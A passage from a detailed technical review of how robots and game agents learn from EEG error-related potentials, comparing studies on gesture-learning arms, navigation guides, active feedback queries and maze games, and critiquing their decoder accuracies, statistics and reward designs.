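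The person judges the arm by the gesture they made, but the arm links the reward to the gesture the sensor recorded. The table shows what happens when the person gestures left. The reward was now 1 for no detected error and −0.25 for a detected error.

| Recorded gesture | Arm moves | Error potential | Reward | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Not detected | 1 | Helps |
| Left | Left | Detected (false alarm) | −0.25 | Harms |
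| Left | Right | Not detected (miss) | 1 | Harms |
| Left | Right | Detected | −0.25 | Helps |
| Right | Left | Not detected | 1 | Harms |
| Right | Left | Detected (false alarm) | −0.25 | Helps, mistakes cancel |
| Right | Right | Not detected (miss) | 1 | Helps, mistakes cancel |
| Right | Right | Detected | −0.25 | Harms |

In the last row, the sensor misreads the gesture, and the arm responds correctly to what the sensor recorded. The person objects, the decoder detects the objection, and the arm loses reward for a mapping it should keep. In the row above, the decoder misses the objection, so the arm receives the reward it should. The sensor's and decoder's mistakes cancel out for learning, but the arm still moves the wrong way.

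With more than two gestures, a misreading can also be harmless. One participant gestured upward, the sensor recorded forward and the arm moved right. The movement matched neither gesture, so the penalty was correct. Of the nine misread gestures in that session, six produced a misleading reward, two cancelled a decoder mistake and one did no harm.

### Starting with and without examples

The recordings came from an experiment that the group describes in *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals* (Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner). Eight people used three gestures for about 30 trials, then heard a tone and added a fourth, upward gesture. Most sessions had 90 trials. The algorithm began with up to three examples and perfect feedback on them in 20 warm-start sessions, and with no examples in 17 cold-start sessions.

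| | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions, judged by the gesture the person made | 12.6% | 31.8% |
| Wrong actions, judged by the gesture the sensor recorded | 7.8% | 28.3% |
| Errors the decoder missed | 28.8% | 37.3% |
| Correct actions the decoder flagged | 10.5% | 13.6% |

The last two rows show a balanced accuracy of about 80% for warm starts and 75% for cold starts. Both are well below the 90% reported in 2017, even though the laboratory, arm and type of decoder were the same and calibration used more movements (540 instead of 360). The method therefore seems unlikely to reach 90% every time. In the warm-start sessions, half of all alarms were false.

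The first two rows show how much the sensor contributed. With a warm start, judging the arm by the gesture it received removes nearly five of the 12.6 percentage points, so a better hand tracker might have helped as much as a better brain decoder.

Learning was clearly better in the warm-start sessions, which began with a few examples, but the comparison is flawed because every participant did those sessions first and was more tired in the cold-start sessions. This order was meant to spare them the frustration of watching an untrained arm. One person stopped after a single cold-start session because of tiredness. The statistical tests also treat the 37 sessions as independent, although they came from only eight people.

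In one cold-start session, the arm failed to learn. The decoder missed most of the arm's errors, so the arm kept receiving rewards for them.

### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

A missed error reinforces a wrong mapping, and a false alarm weakens a correct one. Kim and colleagues conclude from the 2020 data that misses do more harm, citing the correlation between the numbers of misses and wrong actions, which was 0.93 for cold starts and 0.72 for warm ones. But a decoder can miss an error only if the arm makes one, so misses would rise with wrong actions anyway. The number of correctly detected errors also correlated with the number of wrong actions, at 0.62 and 0.93, though detecting errors surely didn't cause them.

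The rates give a fairer comparison of missed errors and false positives. In cold-start sessions, wrong actions correlated more strongly with the share of errors missed (0.71) than with the false positive rate (0.49). In warm-start sessions the order reversed, with correlations of 0.21 for the share missed (not statistically significant) and 0.58 for the false positive rate. Misses seem to matter more when the arm starts learning from scratch.

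Misses do more harm than false alarms, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the reward sizes. The arm gains 1 for a supposed success and loses only 0.25 for a supposed error. But a miss raises the total reward by 1.25, and a false alarm lowers it by the same amount. A better explanation is that misses and false alarms affect actions with which the robot has different amounts of experience.

To see this, take a gesture that the sensor records the same way every time, and ignore any overlap with other gestures. With the 2020 setting of α = 1, an action that the arm has tried *n* times for a total reward of *S* has the score

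S/(n + 1) + 1/√(n + 1).

An untried action scores 1.00. If the arm's first action is wrong and the decoder misses the error, that action's score rises to 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21. This is higher than the score of the untried correct action, so the arm repeats its mistake. If the decoder detects the second error, the score falls to 0.83 and the arm tries another action. The first miss therefore causes one extra error, and a second miss would cause more.

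A correct action with nine successes scores 1.22, and a false alarm lowers this to 1.10. If the arm has tried each wrong action once and received a penalty, those actions score 0.58, so the arm still chooses the correct one after the false alarm. But a correct action with just one success falls from 1.21 to 0.83 after a false alarm, and the arm then picks a wrong action it hasn't tried.

So false alarms do little harm once the arm has learned a gesture well, which is when most of them occur, because a well-trained arm is nearly always right. This probably explains why participant 5's arm in 2017 performed well despite about 23 of them. They do more harm to new mappings, such as those based on the few examples in a warm start. Misses occur mainly on actions the arm has seldom tried, where one reward has a large effect.

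A missed error may also make the next one harder to detect, because it leads the arm to repeat the action. Kim and colleagues suggest that a person who has seen the arm make the same mistake several times comes to expect it and produces a weaker ErrP. They call this interpretation vague and didn't test it.

### Adding a gesture and changing its meaning

After the fourth gesture was added, the warm-started arm made slightly more errors and then slightly fewer, but neither change was statistically significant. The cold-started arm made significantly fewer errors in the middle third of the session than in the first, despite the new gesture. In the last third, it was again significantly worse than the warm-started arm.

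Kim and colleagues infer that cold-start learning adapts better to change because an arm without fixed responses still explores, and so finds the new action more smoothly. But a cold-started arm was still learning the first three gestures when the fourth was introduced, and its progress on those could easily hide a drop in performance caused by the new one. Kim and colleagues give much the same explanation in the earlier report on these sessions.

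Both reports describe the fourth gesture as a change in what the person wants, but nobody changed the meaning of an existing gesture. The 2017 article says that relearning a gesture's meaning is possible in principle, but that the experiment didn't test it.

The formula suggests that the algorithm would be slow to adapt to a real change of mind, because it averages over its whole history and can't distinguish such a change from a false alarm. After nine successes, it takes ten alarms in a row before the arm tries another action that has already earned one penalty. After 30 successes, it takes 24, even with a perfect decoder.

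### Why detection worked, and longer movements

The task made errors unusually easy to detect. Each movement was short and started at a known time, so the decoder could use the matching segment of EEG. Movements were at least a second apart, so the responses did not overlap. The person had just chosen the gesture and knew immediately whether the arm had made the right movement. None of these advantages is present when the error is an arm passing a little too close to a cereal box.

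The decoder may also have used signals besides the ErrP. Someone who expects the arm to go left and sees it go right will probably move their eyes differently than if it had gone left, and the article describes no step that removes the effect of eye movements. A decoder that relied partly on eye movements would still have taught the arm the right mapping, but it might fail in a task where people's eye movements don't differ between errors and correct actions.

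The group then tested longer movements in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (Kim, Maurus and colleagues). Nine people watched a simulated humanoid robot announce that it would point to a spanner, a screwdriver or a hammer. Its arm moved for five seconds before it pointed, sometimes to the wrong tool. People could guess the tool early, change their minds or wait until the robot pointed, so the ErrP had no fixed starting time. The decoder therefore checked for an ErrP every 0.05 seconds.

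Balanced accuracy averaged 91% (range 80–97%). But the researchers scored only the judgements from a two-second period in which the arm's position left no doubt about the tool. A learning robot would receive the other judgements too, with nothing to mark when that period began. At 20 judgements a second, a false positive rate of 9% would produce about 11 false alarms during six seconds of correct movement and pointing. These would probably cluster, since neighbouring windows share most of their data.

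The training data could make this worse. For wrong movements, the researchers included windows from the earlier part of the reach, but for correct movements they used only windows just before the pointing gesture, so the decoder could have learned to associate the early part of any reach with an error. The two-second test would largely hide this because it compared correct and wrong movements at the same stage.

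In *Asynchronous classification of error-related potentials in human-robot interaction*, Kim, Maurus and colleagues report the same results and acknowledge that long tasks produce many false positives. The robot did not learn from the signal in either paper, and the researchers left that as the next step.

Some of the funding came from M-Rock, which DFKI describes as a project to add human feedback to a system for designing customised robots. DFKI says the project ended in July 2024. As of October 2026, the group doesn't appear to have published a 2025 or 2026 study in which a robot learns from error potentials, so the step from short, separate movements to continuous behaviour remains untested in its work.

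## A navigation robot guided by feedback close to chance

In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019), Akinola, Wang and colleagues trained the simulated navigation robot mentioned earlier, which used decoded errors only to guide its early exploration. Their decoders were right about 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the gesture-learning arm.

### Three stages

The robot measured its distance to obstacles with ten laser beams and also received its heading and the distance and direction of the goal. At each step it could move 0.3 metres forward or turn 30° left or right.

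In the first stage, a person watched the robot make about 800 random moves, one every 1.5 seconds. A route planner worked out the best move at each step, and the software labelled every other move an error. Akinola and colleagues trained a version of EEGNet on 80% of these examples and kept the rest for validation and testing.

In the second stage, the person watched for another 25 minutes while the decoder labelled 1,000 more moves. These labels trained a small neural network, the *guide*, to predict how likely the person was to approve of each possible move in a given situation. The robot always took the move with the highest predicted approval, so its driving changed as the labels came in.

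The person was no longer needed in the third stage, when the robot learned by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. The reward was the sparse one given earlier (+100 for the goal, −100 for a collision, −1 for any other step). The guide controlled the robot in 80% of episodes at the start of training. This share fell steadily to zero by the halfway point, and the robot then used only its own policy.

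As in policy shaping, the labels are not part of the robot's total reward, so the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth. If the decoder flags too many moves of every kind as errors, all the guide's predictions fall, but their order stays the same.

### Why the robot needs a guide

The shortest route took 17–19 steps, and a robot moving at random almost never completes it. Until it does, it can learn only from the −1 and −100 rewards.

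These rewards can teach the robot to stay where it is. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a collision gives a total reward of −100 no matter when it happens, while turning on the spot until the 120-step limit gives about −70. Reaching the goal in 18 steps gives about +69, but a robot that has never reached the goal cannot learn this. Akinola and colleagues report that robots trained on the sparse reward alone either kept hitting obstacles or failed to advance.

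With even a poor guide, one that reaches the goal in one attempt out of ten, about 8% of the episodes at the start of training will end with +100. PPO can then start to make the moves that led to the goal more likely.

### Simulated feedback at 55%, 60% and 70%

Akinola and colleagues first replaced the person with a simulated oracle, a program that compared each move with the planner's and gave the wrong answer at a chosen rate. They scored the robots by *success weighted by path length* (SPL). A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. A robot that takes 24 steps when the shortest path is 18 scores 0.75.

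With feedback that was right 60% or 70% of the time, the robot learned about as well as one trained on a carefully designed dense reward, which also penalised distance from the goal and facing away from it. Feedback that was right 55% of the time was not enough, and the sparse reward alone failed.

The drop in accuracy from 60% to 55% halves the decoder margin J, which quadruples the data needed. As a result, 1,000 labels at 55% are about as informative as 250 at 60%. The limit therefore depends on the number of labels as well as on accuracy, and 55% might have been enough with four times as many labels.

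The task was also small. The goal never moved, and the start was either fixed or somewhere in a square 20 centimetres wide, less than the length of one forward step. If the robot had kept to the best route, 1,000 labels would have come to about 55 per step. Akinola and colleagues acknowledge that they could only demonstrate the method on a simple task with little variation in start and goal.

The oracle was equally likely to make a mistake in any situation, but a real decoder might regularly miss wrong turns because a small turn looks harmless compared with driving at a wall. The guide would then learn to turn too often, and a robot that turns on the spot does no better than one without a guide.

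People's judgements can also change as the robot improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants trained a virtual dog and rated its behaviour on a scale from punishment to praise. Participants tended to rate the first step of the final episode positively if the dog had behaved badly before and negatively otherwise. These ratings were deliberate, so it is unclear how far error potentials shift in the same way.

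### Seven people

Seven people then replaced the oracle in the version with a variable start. Each session took just under an hour, including practice and a five-minute test of the decoder. Akinola and colleagues used each person's guide in five separate training runs.

The guides helped the robot learn for the five people whose decoders were 60–67% accurate, but not for the two whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate. The gains in both speed and final performance were largest for the two people with the most accurate decoders.

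This fits the simulations, but it doesn't establish a threshold at 60%. A five-minute test at 1.5 seconds per move contains about 200 moves, so each measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A decoder measured at 57% could easily be as good as one measured at 60%.

Akinola and colleagues suggest that the two people may not have been engaged enough to produce error potentials, or that their brain responses differed. If their attention faded further during the 25 minutes of guide training, the decoder would have been less accurate than it was in the test, and the real limit would be lower than 56%.

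The percentages are also hard to convert into J, because the article doesn't report the share of wrong moves or the balanced accuracy. If a robot picks one of three moves at random and only one is right, a decoder that always reported an error would be 67% accurate, the same as the best decoder in this experiment. Such a decoder would be useless for guiding the robot, so the five successes suggest that the decoders behind them carried some information.

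### How the design limits the harm from misreading

If the decoder labels a move into a wall as good, the guide may steer the robot into the wall many times. Each collision still carries a penalty of 100, so PPO learns to avoid that move. If the decoded signal were the reward, the robot would be rewarded for that move. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an earlier method that used a trainer's feedback as the reward and learned worse policies when the feedback became inconsistent.

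Keeping the signal out of the reward guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the robot may still not find it. The sparse reward was too hard to learn from alone, so the robot barely improves if its guide never reaches the goal, as happened with two of the seven people. If the guide always takes a long route, the robot could also get stuck on that route, because PPO improves on what it has tried and may never discover the shorter one.

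Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) developed the same principle for deliberate feedback in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*. People compared two situations the robot had reached and clicked on the one closer to the goal. A model trained on these answers chose promising situations for the robot to return to, and the robot explored at random from there.

The policy learned by *hindsight relabelling*, separately from the clicks. This method treats whatever situation the robot ended up in as its goal. For example, a failed attempt to reach a shelf that ends at the table becomes a correct demonstration of how to reach the table. Wrong clicks can send the robot to unhelpful places, but it still learns correctly how to get there.

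When Torne and colleagues added large amounts of noise to simulated answers, the robot took longer but still learned the task. A method that turned the same kind of answers into a reward did worse, which they attribute to false peaks in the learned reward where a policy can get stuck. Their robot also sometimes explored from places the model rated poorly, so a mistakenly low rating made visits to a place less likely but still possible. The guide in the navigation experiment has no such safeguard while it controls the robot, but its share of the episodes soon falls.

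### Preferences the robot doesn't keep

The same separation stops the robot from learning anything lasting about what the person wants. Suppose the person dislikes it when the robot passes close to a vase, and the decoder detects this. The guide learns to take a four-step detour, and early in training the robot often follows it. But the sparse reward subtracts a point for each extra step and adds nothing for keeping away from the vase, so PPO will tend to drop the detour once the robot finds the shorter route.

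A designer who knew about the vase could add a penalty for going near it, but then the brain signal would not be needed to express that preference. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* instead includes the decoded signal in the reward, so both the preference and the decoder's mistakes can affect the final behaviour.

The experiment couldn't have detected whether the method missed a person's preference for a route other than the shortest. In calibration, the software used the planner's shortest route to decide which moves counted as errors, so if someone objected to a move on that route, it labelled their brain response "correct". SPL also rewards short routes. The results therefore show that EEG can help a robot find a route the software could already compute. This is a useful test of the method, but it provides little evidence about tasks where only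 the person knows the answer.

### Asking only when the robot is unsure

The first version of the robot used up labels on situations it already handled well, because after every collision it had to drive back to the obstacle while the person judged each step again. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (Zizhao Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020), from the same group at Columbia University, describes a method that requests feedback only when the robot is uncertain. (Zizhao Wang is not the Wang of the surrogate-reward study.) The simulated robot moved quickly when its uncertainty was low and slowed down when it needed a judgement.

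To decide when to ask, the new guide estimates two quantities for each move: the evidence that it is good, *g*, and the evidence that it is bad, *b*. From these it computes

predicted approval = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

confidence = (g + b) / (g + b + 2).

With no evidence, approval is 0.5 and confidence is 0. If *g* is 3 and *b* is 1, both are 0.67. The robot asked for feedback when its confidence was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on how noisy the feedback was.

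Wang and colleagues also kept a second, "purified" store of labels. They added a label to it only if the guide predicted the same label with high confidence. Labels in this store were 80% accurate when the original feedback was 60% accurate, and 88% accurate when it was 70% accurate. The guide trained on samples from both stores.

In a harder test of the method, a simulated arm had to carry a block around an obstacle. The arm moved on a grid of 21 × 21 × 11 positions with six possible moves, and the shortest path took 33–41 steps. The guide made all the moves for the first 20% of training. After that, the robot used its own policy but also imitated past actions that had led to a higher total reward than it currently estimated. The rewards in this comparison came from the task, so the robot copied only the guide's successes.

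With simulated feedback at 60% and 70% accuracy, the arm learned the task in most runs. Removing active queries lowered the guide's performance by 55% at 60% accuracy and by 43% at 70%, and removing the purified store lowered it by 23% and 40%. At 60% accuracy without active queries, the final result was close to that of the sparse reward alone.

The dense reward failed in every run. It penalised distance from the goal, so the arm moved towards the goal and got stuck at the obstacle. This shows how easily a hand-written reward can go wrong, but the dense reward was a weak baseline. The researchers already had a planner that could measure distance along a path around the obstacle, and a reward based on that distance would probably have worked.

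Six people then each watched 20 minutes of calibration (about 600 moves) and 30 minutes of guide training. The method worked for four, including one whose guide was poor. It failed for the other two, whose decoders were about 51% accurate. The human experiment had no comparison condition without active queries, so the evidence that asking selectively helps comes only from the simulations.

Both additions could make systematic misreading worse. The guide's confidence depends on how much evidence it has, whether or not that evidence is correct. If the decoder repeatedly misses the same wrong move, the guide rates the move as good with high confidence and stops requesting feedback on it. The purified store then keeps the mistaken approvals and leaves out the few correct objections. The oracle's errors were random, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

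### The same design with a dry electrode cap

In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) repeated the three stages with a different learning algorithm and a cap whose electrodes need no gel. A simulated arm again had to carry a block past an obstacle. Three people trained a guide through EEG and three by pressing keys for "correct" or "incorrect", with 1,000 labels each. The researchers then flipped 30% of each keyboard user's answers at random and trained a second guide on the result.

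Each guide then supported ten training runs of 8,000 episodes, with up to 160 steps per episode. That is up to 1,280 steps for each human label, so the design greatly reduces how much people have to watch.

| Source of feedback | Average SPL | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, AUC 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.57–0.61 |
| EEG, AUC 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.14–0.54 |
| EEG, AUC 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.46–0.69 |
| Keyboard, all answers kept (three people) | 0.62–0.65 | – |
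| Keyboard, 30% flipped (three people) | 0.48–0.69 | – |
| Sparse reward only | 0.23 | 0.05–0.41 |

The decoder closest to chance guided the robot as well as the most accurate one, while the middle decoder was hardly better than no guidance. These results don't fit a simple accuracy threshold. Vukelić and colleagues suggest that the person using the middle decoder was less engaged, misunderstood the task or couldn't use the system well. The middle decoder also had the widest interval, although they conclude that more accurate decoders made learning less variable.

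The AUCs are uncertain because the test sets were small. The researchers set aside 60 of 400 calibration moves (15%) for testing, which gives a margin of error of about 0.15 for a decoder near chance. The decoder measured at 0.53 could therefore have been better than the one measured at 0.65.

The guide may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the brain signal. A guide that keeps choosing the same direction in similar situations carries the arm further than random moves do, and may bring it to the goal more often by luck. A guide trained on shuffled labels would have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

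The participants' task was also simpler than judging a route. A green arrow on the screen showed the correct direction before each move, so they only had to notice whether the arm followed it.

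## Grid games in which some errors are harder to read than others

The simulated oracles in the navigation experiments were wrong equally often for every kind of move, but real decoders may be more accurate for some moves than for others. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu and colleagues (2020) used error potentials to help an agent learn a maze and measured how decoder accuracy differed across actions. Agarwal, a co-author, describes the work more fully in a doctoral thesis, *On the Interplay Between Brain-Computer Interfaces and Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020).

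### The games and the recordings

People watched a program play three simple games, at one move every 1.5 seconds:

- In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right along a row of 20 squares towards a target at most three squares away.
- In Catch, an egg falls one square per step on a 10 × 10 grid, and a basket moves left, moves right or stays where it is.
- In Maze, the player moves in four directions through a fixed maze on a 10 × 10 grid. If it runs into a wall, it blinks and stays put.

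The program made a wrong move 20% of the time. The researchers recorded all the EEG before training any agent and used the stored responses as feedback, so nobody watched an agent learn.

The number of participants is unclear. The paper reports five in its text, but one of its tables lists decoder accuracies for twelve. Agarwal reports twelve people for Maze, eight for Catch and six for Wobble, with six playing all three. The decoding results below are averages over six people, and the training results come from five.

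| Game | AUC | Balanced accuracy | J | Trials per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.89 | 80% | 0.60 | 6 |
| Catch | 0.83 | 74% | 0.48 | 11 |
| Wobble | 0.77 | 70% | 0.39 | 18 |

The last three columns are calculated from Agarwal's hit rates using the earlier formula for comparing two actions. The simplest game had the worst decoding. Agarwal attributes the good result for Maze to its clear display and short sessions. These averages may overstate how well the decoder works, because its AUC over all 25 recordings in the thesis was only 0.74.

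Making errors more common didn't seem to weaken the response. Accuracy was 75.7% when the program was wrong on 20% of moves and 75.2% when it was wrong on 40%. This is mildly reassuring about calibrating on rare errors, though an untrained agent can be wrong on far more than 40% of moves.

Timing errors mattered more. The low-cost amplifier sent its data over Bluetooth and sometimes lost packets, which shifts the EEG relative to the move that prompted the response. In a simulation, random shifts of up to 40 milliseconds in either direction cut accuracy from 73.2% to 64.1%. By the same formula, an agent would then need 36 trials per action instead of 12.

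### Using a decoder in a game it hasn't seen

Calibration requires knowing which moves are wrong, and in a new task nobody may know. The researchers therefore tried training the decoder on one game and using it on another. A decoder trained on Catch reached an AUC of 0.81 on Maze. (The project's poster, *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback* by Agarwal, Xu and colleagues, prints 0.9078 where the paper has 0.8078. The poster's figure is probably a misprint, since it would beat a decoder trained on Maze itself.)

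Agarwal also tested an improved decoder that combines the response's location on the scalp, timing and frequencies. Its accuracy on Maze was 84.4% when trained on Maze and 70.9% when trained on the other two games. The thesis describes this as capturing 84% of the variability, but that figure is just the second accuracy divided by the first. Guessing would score 50%, so J is a fairer comparison. It fell from 0.69 to 0.42, meaning the transferred decoder kept about 61% of the margin over guessing.

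Accuracy also varied widely between people, which the average doesn't show. One person's transferred decoder was right 84.0% of the time, and another's was right 54.9% of the time, which is close to useless.

The improved decoder can also leave a move unlabeled when its confidence is low. Across all recordings, discarding the least certain 28% of moves raised accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Because the remaining labels are more accurate, a person would have to watch about a quarter fewer moves in total, including the discarded ones. But if the agent treats a discarded move as one with no error, kinds of error that produce weak responses will go unpunished even more often.

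### A penalty at every step

In the simpler of the two training methods, the agent loses 0.75 points whenever the decoder detects an error. The maze's own reward is sparse, depending only on whether the agent wins or loses, so the penalty is a form of reward shaping. Training ended when the agent had won 32 episodes in a row.

The agent used a form of deep Q-learning that tracks its own uncertainty. It needed 274.6 episodes without feedback and 142.0 with it, a 1.94-fold speed-up. The feedback required about 2,070 brain responses, or 52 minutes of watching.

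With a simpler agent that explored by making random moves, the same penalty gave a 1.52-fold speed-up. Agarwal also tried letting the decoded errors influence only the agent's choice of action, not its value estimates. The two versions of this gave 1.25-fold and 1.125-fold speed-ups. Keeping the signal out of the reward protects the agent from bad labels, as it did for the navigation robot, but here it also reduced the speed-up considerably.

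In a simulation where the decoder made random errors, feedback that was right 80% of the time cut training from 170.8 episodes to 102.2, and feedback that was right 68% of the time cut it to 129.4. Below about 65% accuracy, the agent learned more slowly than with no feedback.

This is consistent with the rule that feedback with any J above zero favors correct moves on average. At 60% accuracy, the average penalty is 0.45 for a wrong move and 0.30 for a correct one, but the penalty for any single move is either 0 or 0.75. Over a 20-step route, this noise gives the total penalty a standard deviation of about 1.6, more than ten times the 0.15 difference the agent is trying to detect. The agent could average out the noise over thousands of episodes, but the goal was to finish in fewer than 200.

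The unaided agent took 170.8 episodes in the simulation but 274.6 in the main experiment, although Agarwal describes the same algorithm on the same maze. Against a baseline of 170.8, the main result of 142.0 episodes would be only 1.2 times as fast.

### A reward learned before training

The second method needs EEG from the person only at the start. The person watches 10 or 20 recorded runs through the maze, called trajectories, which contain some wrong moves, and the decoder labels every move. The researchers fit a model of the person's judgement to those labels and turn it into a reward, which they then use to train the agent.

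The model is a *soft-Q function*. It gives each move *a* in each state *s* a score Q(s, a), and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α), where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α).

V(s) is a smoothed version of the best score in that state, and α sets how strongly the model favours the best move. Suppose α is 1, "up" scores 2 and the other three moves score 0. Then V is 2.34, and the model gives "up" a probability of 71% and each of the others just under 10%.

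Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. If the decoder found no error after a move, training raises P for that move. If it found an error, training raises 1 − P, which lowers that move's score relative to the alternatives.

These probabilities depend only on differences between scores in the same state. Adding 50 to every score in one square would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine the scores' overall level. The method sets this level with a baseline *t(s)*, which depends on the state but not on the move. Agarwal justifies the baseline by saying it stabilises training.

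The reward comes from the standard relation between rewards and values, rearranged:

r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state. Subtracting a baseline from the scores changes this reward by γt(s′) − t(s). This is the kind of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, so a poor choice of baseline can slow the agent down but can't by itself teach it the wrong route.

Xu and colleagues then add r′ to the task reward with a weight of 3e^(−n/80), where *n* is the number of episodes so far. The weight starts at 3, halves every 55 episodes and falls to 0.1 after about 270. Early in training the agent mostly follows the person's judgement as the model has reconstructed it. Later the task reward takes over, so persistent decoder mistakes lose their influence. So does anything the person wanted that the task reward leaves out. (The robot arm in the next section uses a fixed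 weight, which doesn't fade.)

| Feedback | Episodes to learn the maze | Brain responses used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 274.6 | 0 |
| Penalty at every step | 142.0 | 2,070 |
| Reward learned from 10 trajectories | 122.6 | – |
| Reward learned from 20 trajectories | 88.9 | 506 |

The two headline results are a 2.25-fold speed-up and 75.56% fewer queries to the person. The poster lists them together, but in the thesis the speed-up is for 10 trajectories and the reduction in queries is for 20. The speed-up with 20 trajectories was 3.28-fold. At 1.5 seconds a move, 506 responses take about 13 minutes to collect.

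Training stopped long before the neural reward had faded. Its weight was still about 1.0 after 89 episodes and about 0.65 after 123. The experiment therefore shows that the agent learned quickly with the neural reward, but not how it would behave after that reward had faded.

### How much came from the trajectories themselves

Oddly, learning was faster with a quarter of the labels than with feedback on every step. This may be because the model looks ahead, so its reward reflects the whole route instead of a single move. It can also average several labels for the same move before training begins.

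The trajectories also carry information. The researchers prepared them with the help of an expert, and if most of the moves were right, copying them would be a good start. The training rule allows this, because a decoder that never detected an error would mark every move as right, and the model would learn to copy them all.

For example, a square might have two possible moves, with the right one appearing eight times in the trajectories and the wrong one twice. The model gives the right move a probability of 82% with the Maze decoder's hit rates (84% for correct moves and 77% for wrong ones), compared with 80% with a decoder that never fires. If the trajectories had the same 20% error rate as the recordings, the EEG would add very little in such a square.

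The decoder would matter more where the demonstrated moves were often wrong. Still, Agarwal's thesis doesn't report the obvious control of training the model with every move marked "right".

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of worse labels using data from two people whose decoders were 71% and 78% accurate. They compared the soft-Q reward with one from a plain neural network, whose reward lost more of its benefit as the labels got worse. This could be because the soft-Q model averages out some of the noise, or because it relies partly on the demonstrated moves, which don't get worse with the decoder. Two people are too few to say how large the advantage is. If the two hit rates are similar, going from 78% to 71% about doubles the trials needed per action, so the difference between the decoders is meaningful, but neither was close to chance.

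### Which errors the decoder misses

The paper's most important result for a reward built on error potentials is that the decoder misread some actions more often than others. Accuracy varied about twice as much across wrong actions as across correct ones, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.14. The decoder detected 77% of wrong moves and 72% of cases in which the player wrongly stood still.

The two standard deviations probably exaggerate the difference. The program was right 80% of the time, and a square usually has one right move and up to three wrong ones, so each wrong action may have had only about a twelfth as many recordings as each correct one. Hit rates vary more by chance when they are based on fewer recordings. A uniform decoder with a 77% hit rate would show a spread of 0.30 with two recordings per wrong action, and 0.14 with seven recordings per correct action. Judging whether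 the measured spread is real therefore requires knowing how many recordings were used for each action.

The difference is clearer when the decoder was trained on another game. Agarwal trained a decoder on Wobble and Catch and tested it on Maze, where it detected 79% of wrong moves into a new square but only 56% of those into a wall. Similarly, a decoder trained on Wobble, where the cursor always moves, was 64% accurate in Catch when the basket moved and 55% accurate when it stayed put. A decoder trained on left and right movements worked as well for up and down.

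Agarwal suggests that people react more strongly to more important errors. A wrong move wastes two steps, one out and one back, while running into a wall wastes only one. But the two errors also look different. The decoder had learned from errors in which something visibly moved, whereas a player that hits a wall only blinks. The blink may produce a different response, or the same response at a different time. Both explanations fit the maze results because the error that wastes more steps is also the more visible one. If visibility is the cause, a failure to act that changes nothing on the screen could be hard to detect, however important it is.

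In one square of the maze, two moves were equally good, so labeling moves as right or wrong made little sense, and accuracy was close to chance. Low accuracy can therefore come from bad labels as well as from a weak brain response.

Agarwal, Gupta and Raghupathy have published EEG recordings from Maze in *EEG Error Related Potential signal using an atari-based maze game*. Other researchers could use them to check how much of this variation is reproducible.

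### What such a reward teaches

With a penalty of 0.75 and detection rates of 77% for wrong moves and 72% for wrongly standing still, the average penalties for these errors are 0.58 and 0.54. A correct action receives an average penalty of 0.12 because of false alarms. The correct action is clearly the best, and the difference between the two errors is too small to matter in a short experiment. An agent would need about 940 trials of each error to detect that difference by the standard used earlier.

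The gap is much wider with the transferred decoder. The penalty is 0.59 for a wrong move and 0.42 for running into a wall, and about 47 trials of each would be enough to tell them apart. Suppose the decoder also flags 25% of correct moves, giving them a penalty of 0.19. If an agent can't yet tell which of three open directions is right, picking one brings an average penalty of 0.46, compared with 0.42 for walking into the wall. An agent that considers only the next step will therefore choose the wall. Once it has narrowed the options to two, a guess brings an average penalty of 0.39, so it will move again.

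The agent therefore learns from this reward to hesitate when it is unsure. In Maze this mostly wastes time, because the right move still carries the smallest penalty and standing still brings a new penalty at nearly every other step. The bias makes some sense there, since a wrong move sets the player back further than standing still.

Penalizing the agent less for standing still than for moving the wrong way makes less sense in Catch. If the egg is two columns away and two squares above the basket, making either error for one step loses the egg. The problem is more serious for a car that should brake, because the error the decoder is more likely to miss is the one that causes the crash.

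The scale of the reward also matters. If rewards are +1 and −1 and the decoder detects the agent's inaction 56% of the time, the agent loses only about 0.1 per step by waiting. If the decoder detected inaction less than 50% of the time, the agent would gain by waiting, as the robot did by pacing back and forth under the cautious detector.

If the spread of 0.28 is real, some wrong actions trigger alarms far less often than these averages. A wrong action two standard deviations below the mean would trigger an alarm 21% of the time. A correct action one standard deviation above the mean for correct actions would trigger one 30% of the time, so the agent would prefer the wrong action, as in the cereal box example.

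### The comparison with button presses

The researchers also tested how well people could judge each move by pressing a key. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to watch Maze and press one arrow key for a correct move and another for a wrong one. They collected 281 responses across three speeds and discarded the 94 in which the worker had answered fewer than half the moves.

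| Feedback | Correct moves recognised | Wrong moves recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, 1.5 seconds per move | 74.1% | 53.4% |
| Keys, 1.0 second per move | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| Keys, 0.5 seconds per move | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| EEG, 1.5 seconds per move | 83.6% | 77.0% |

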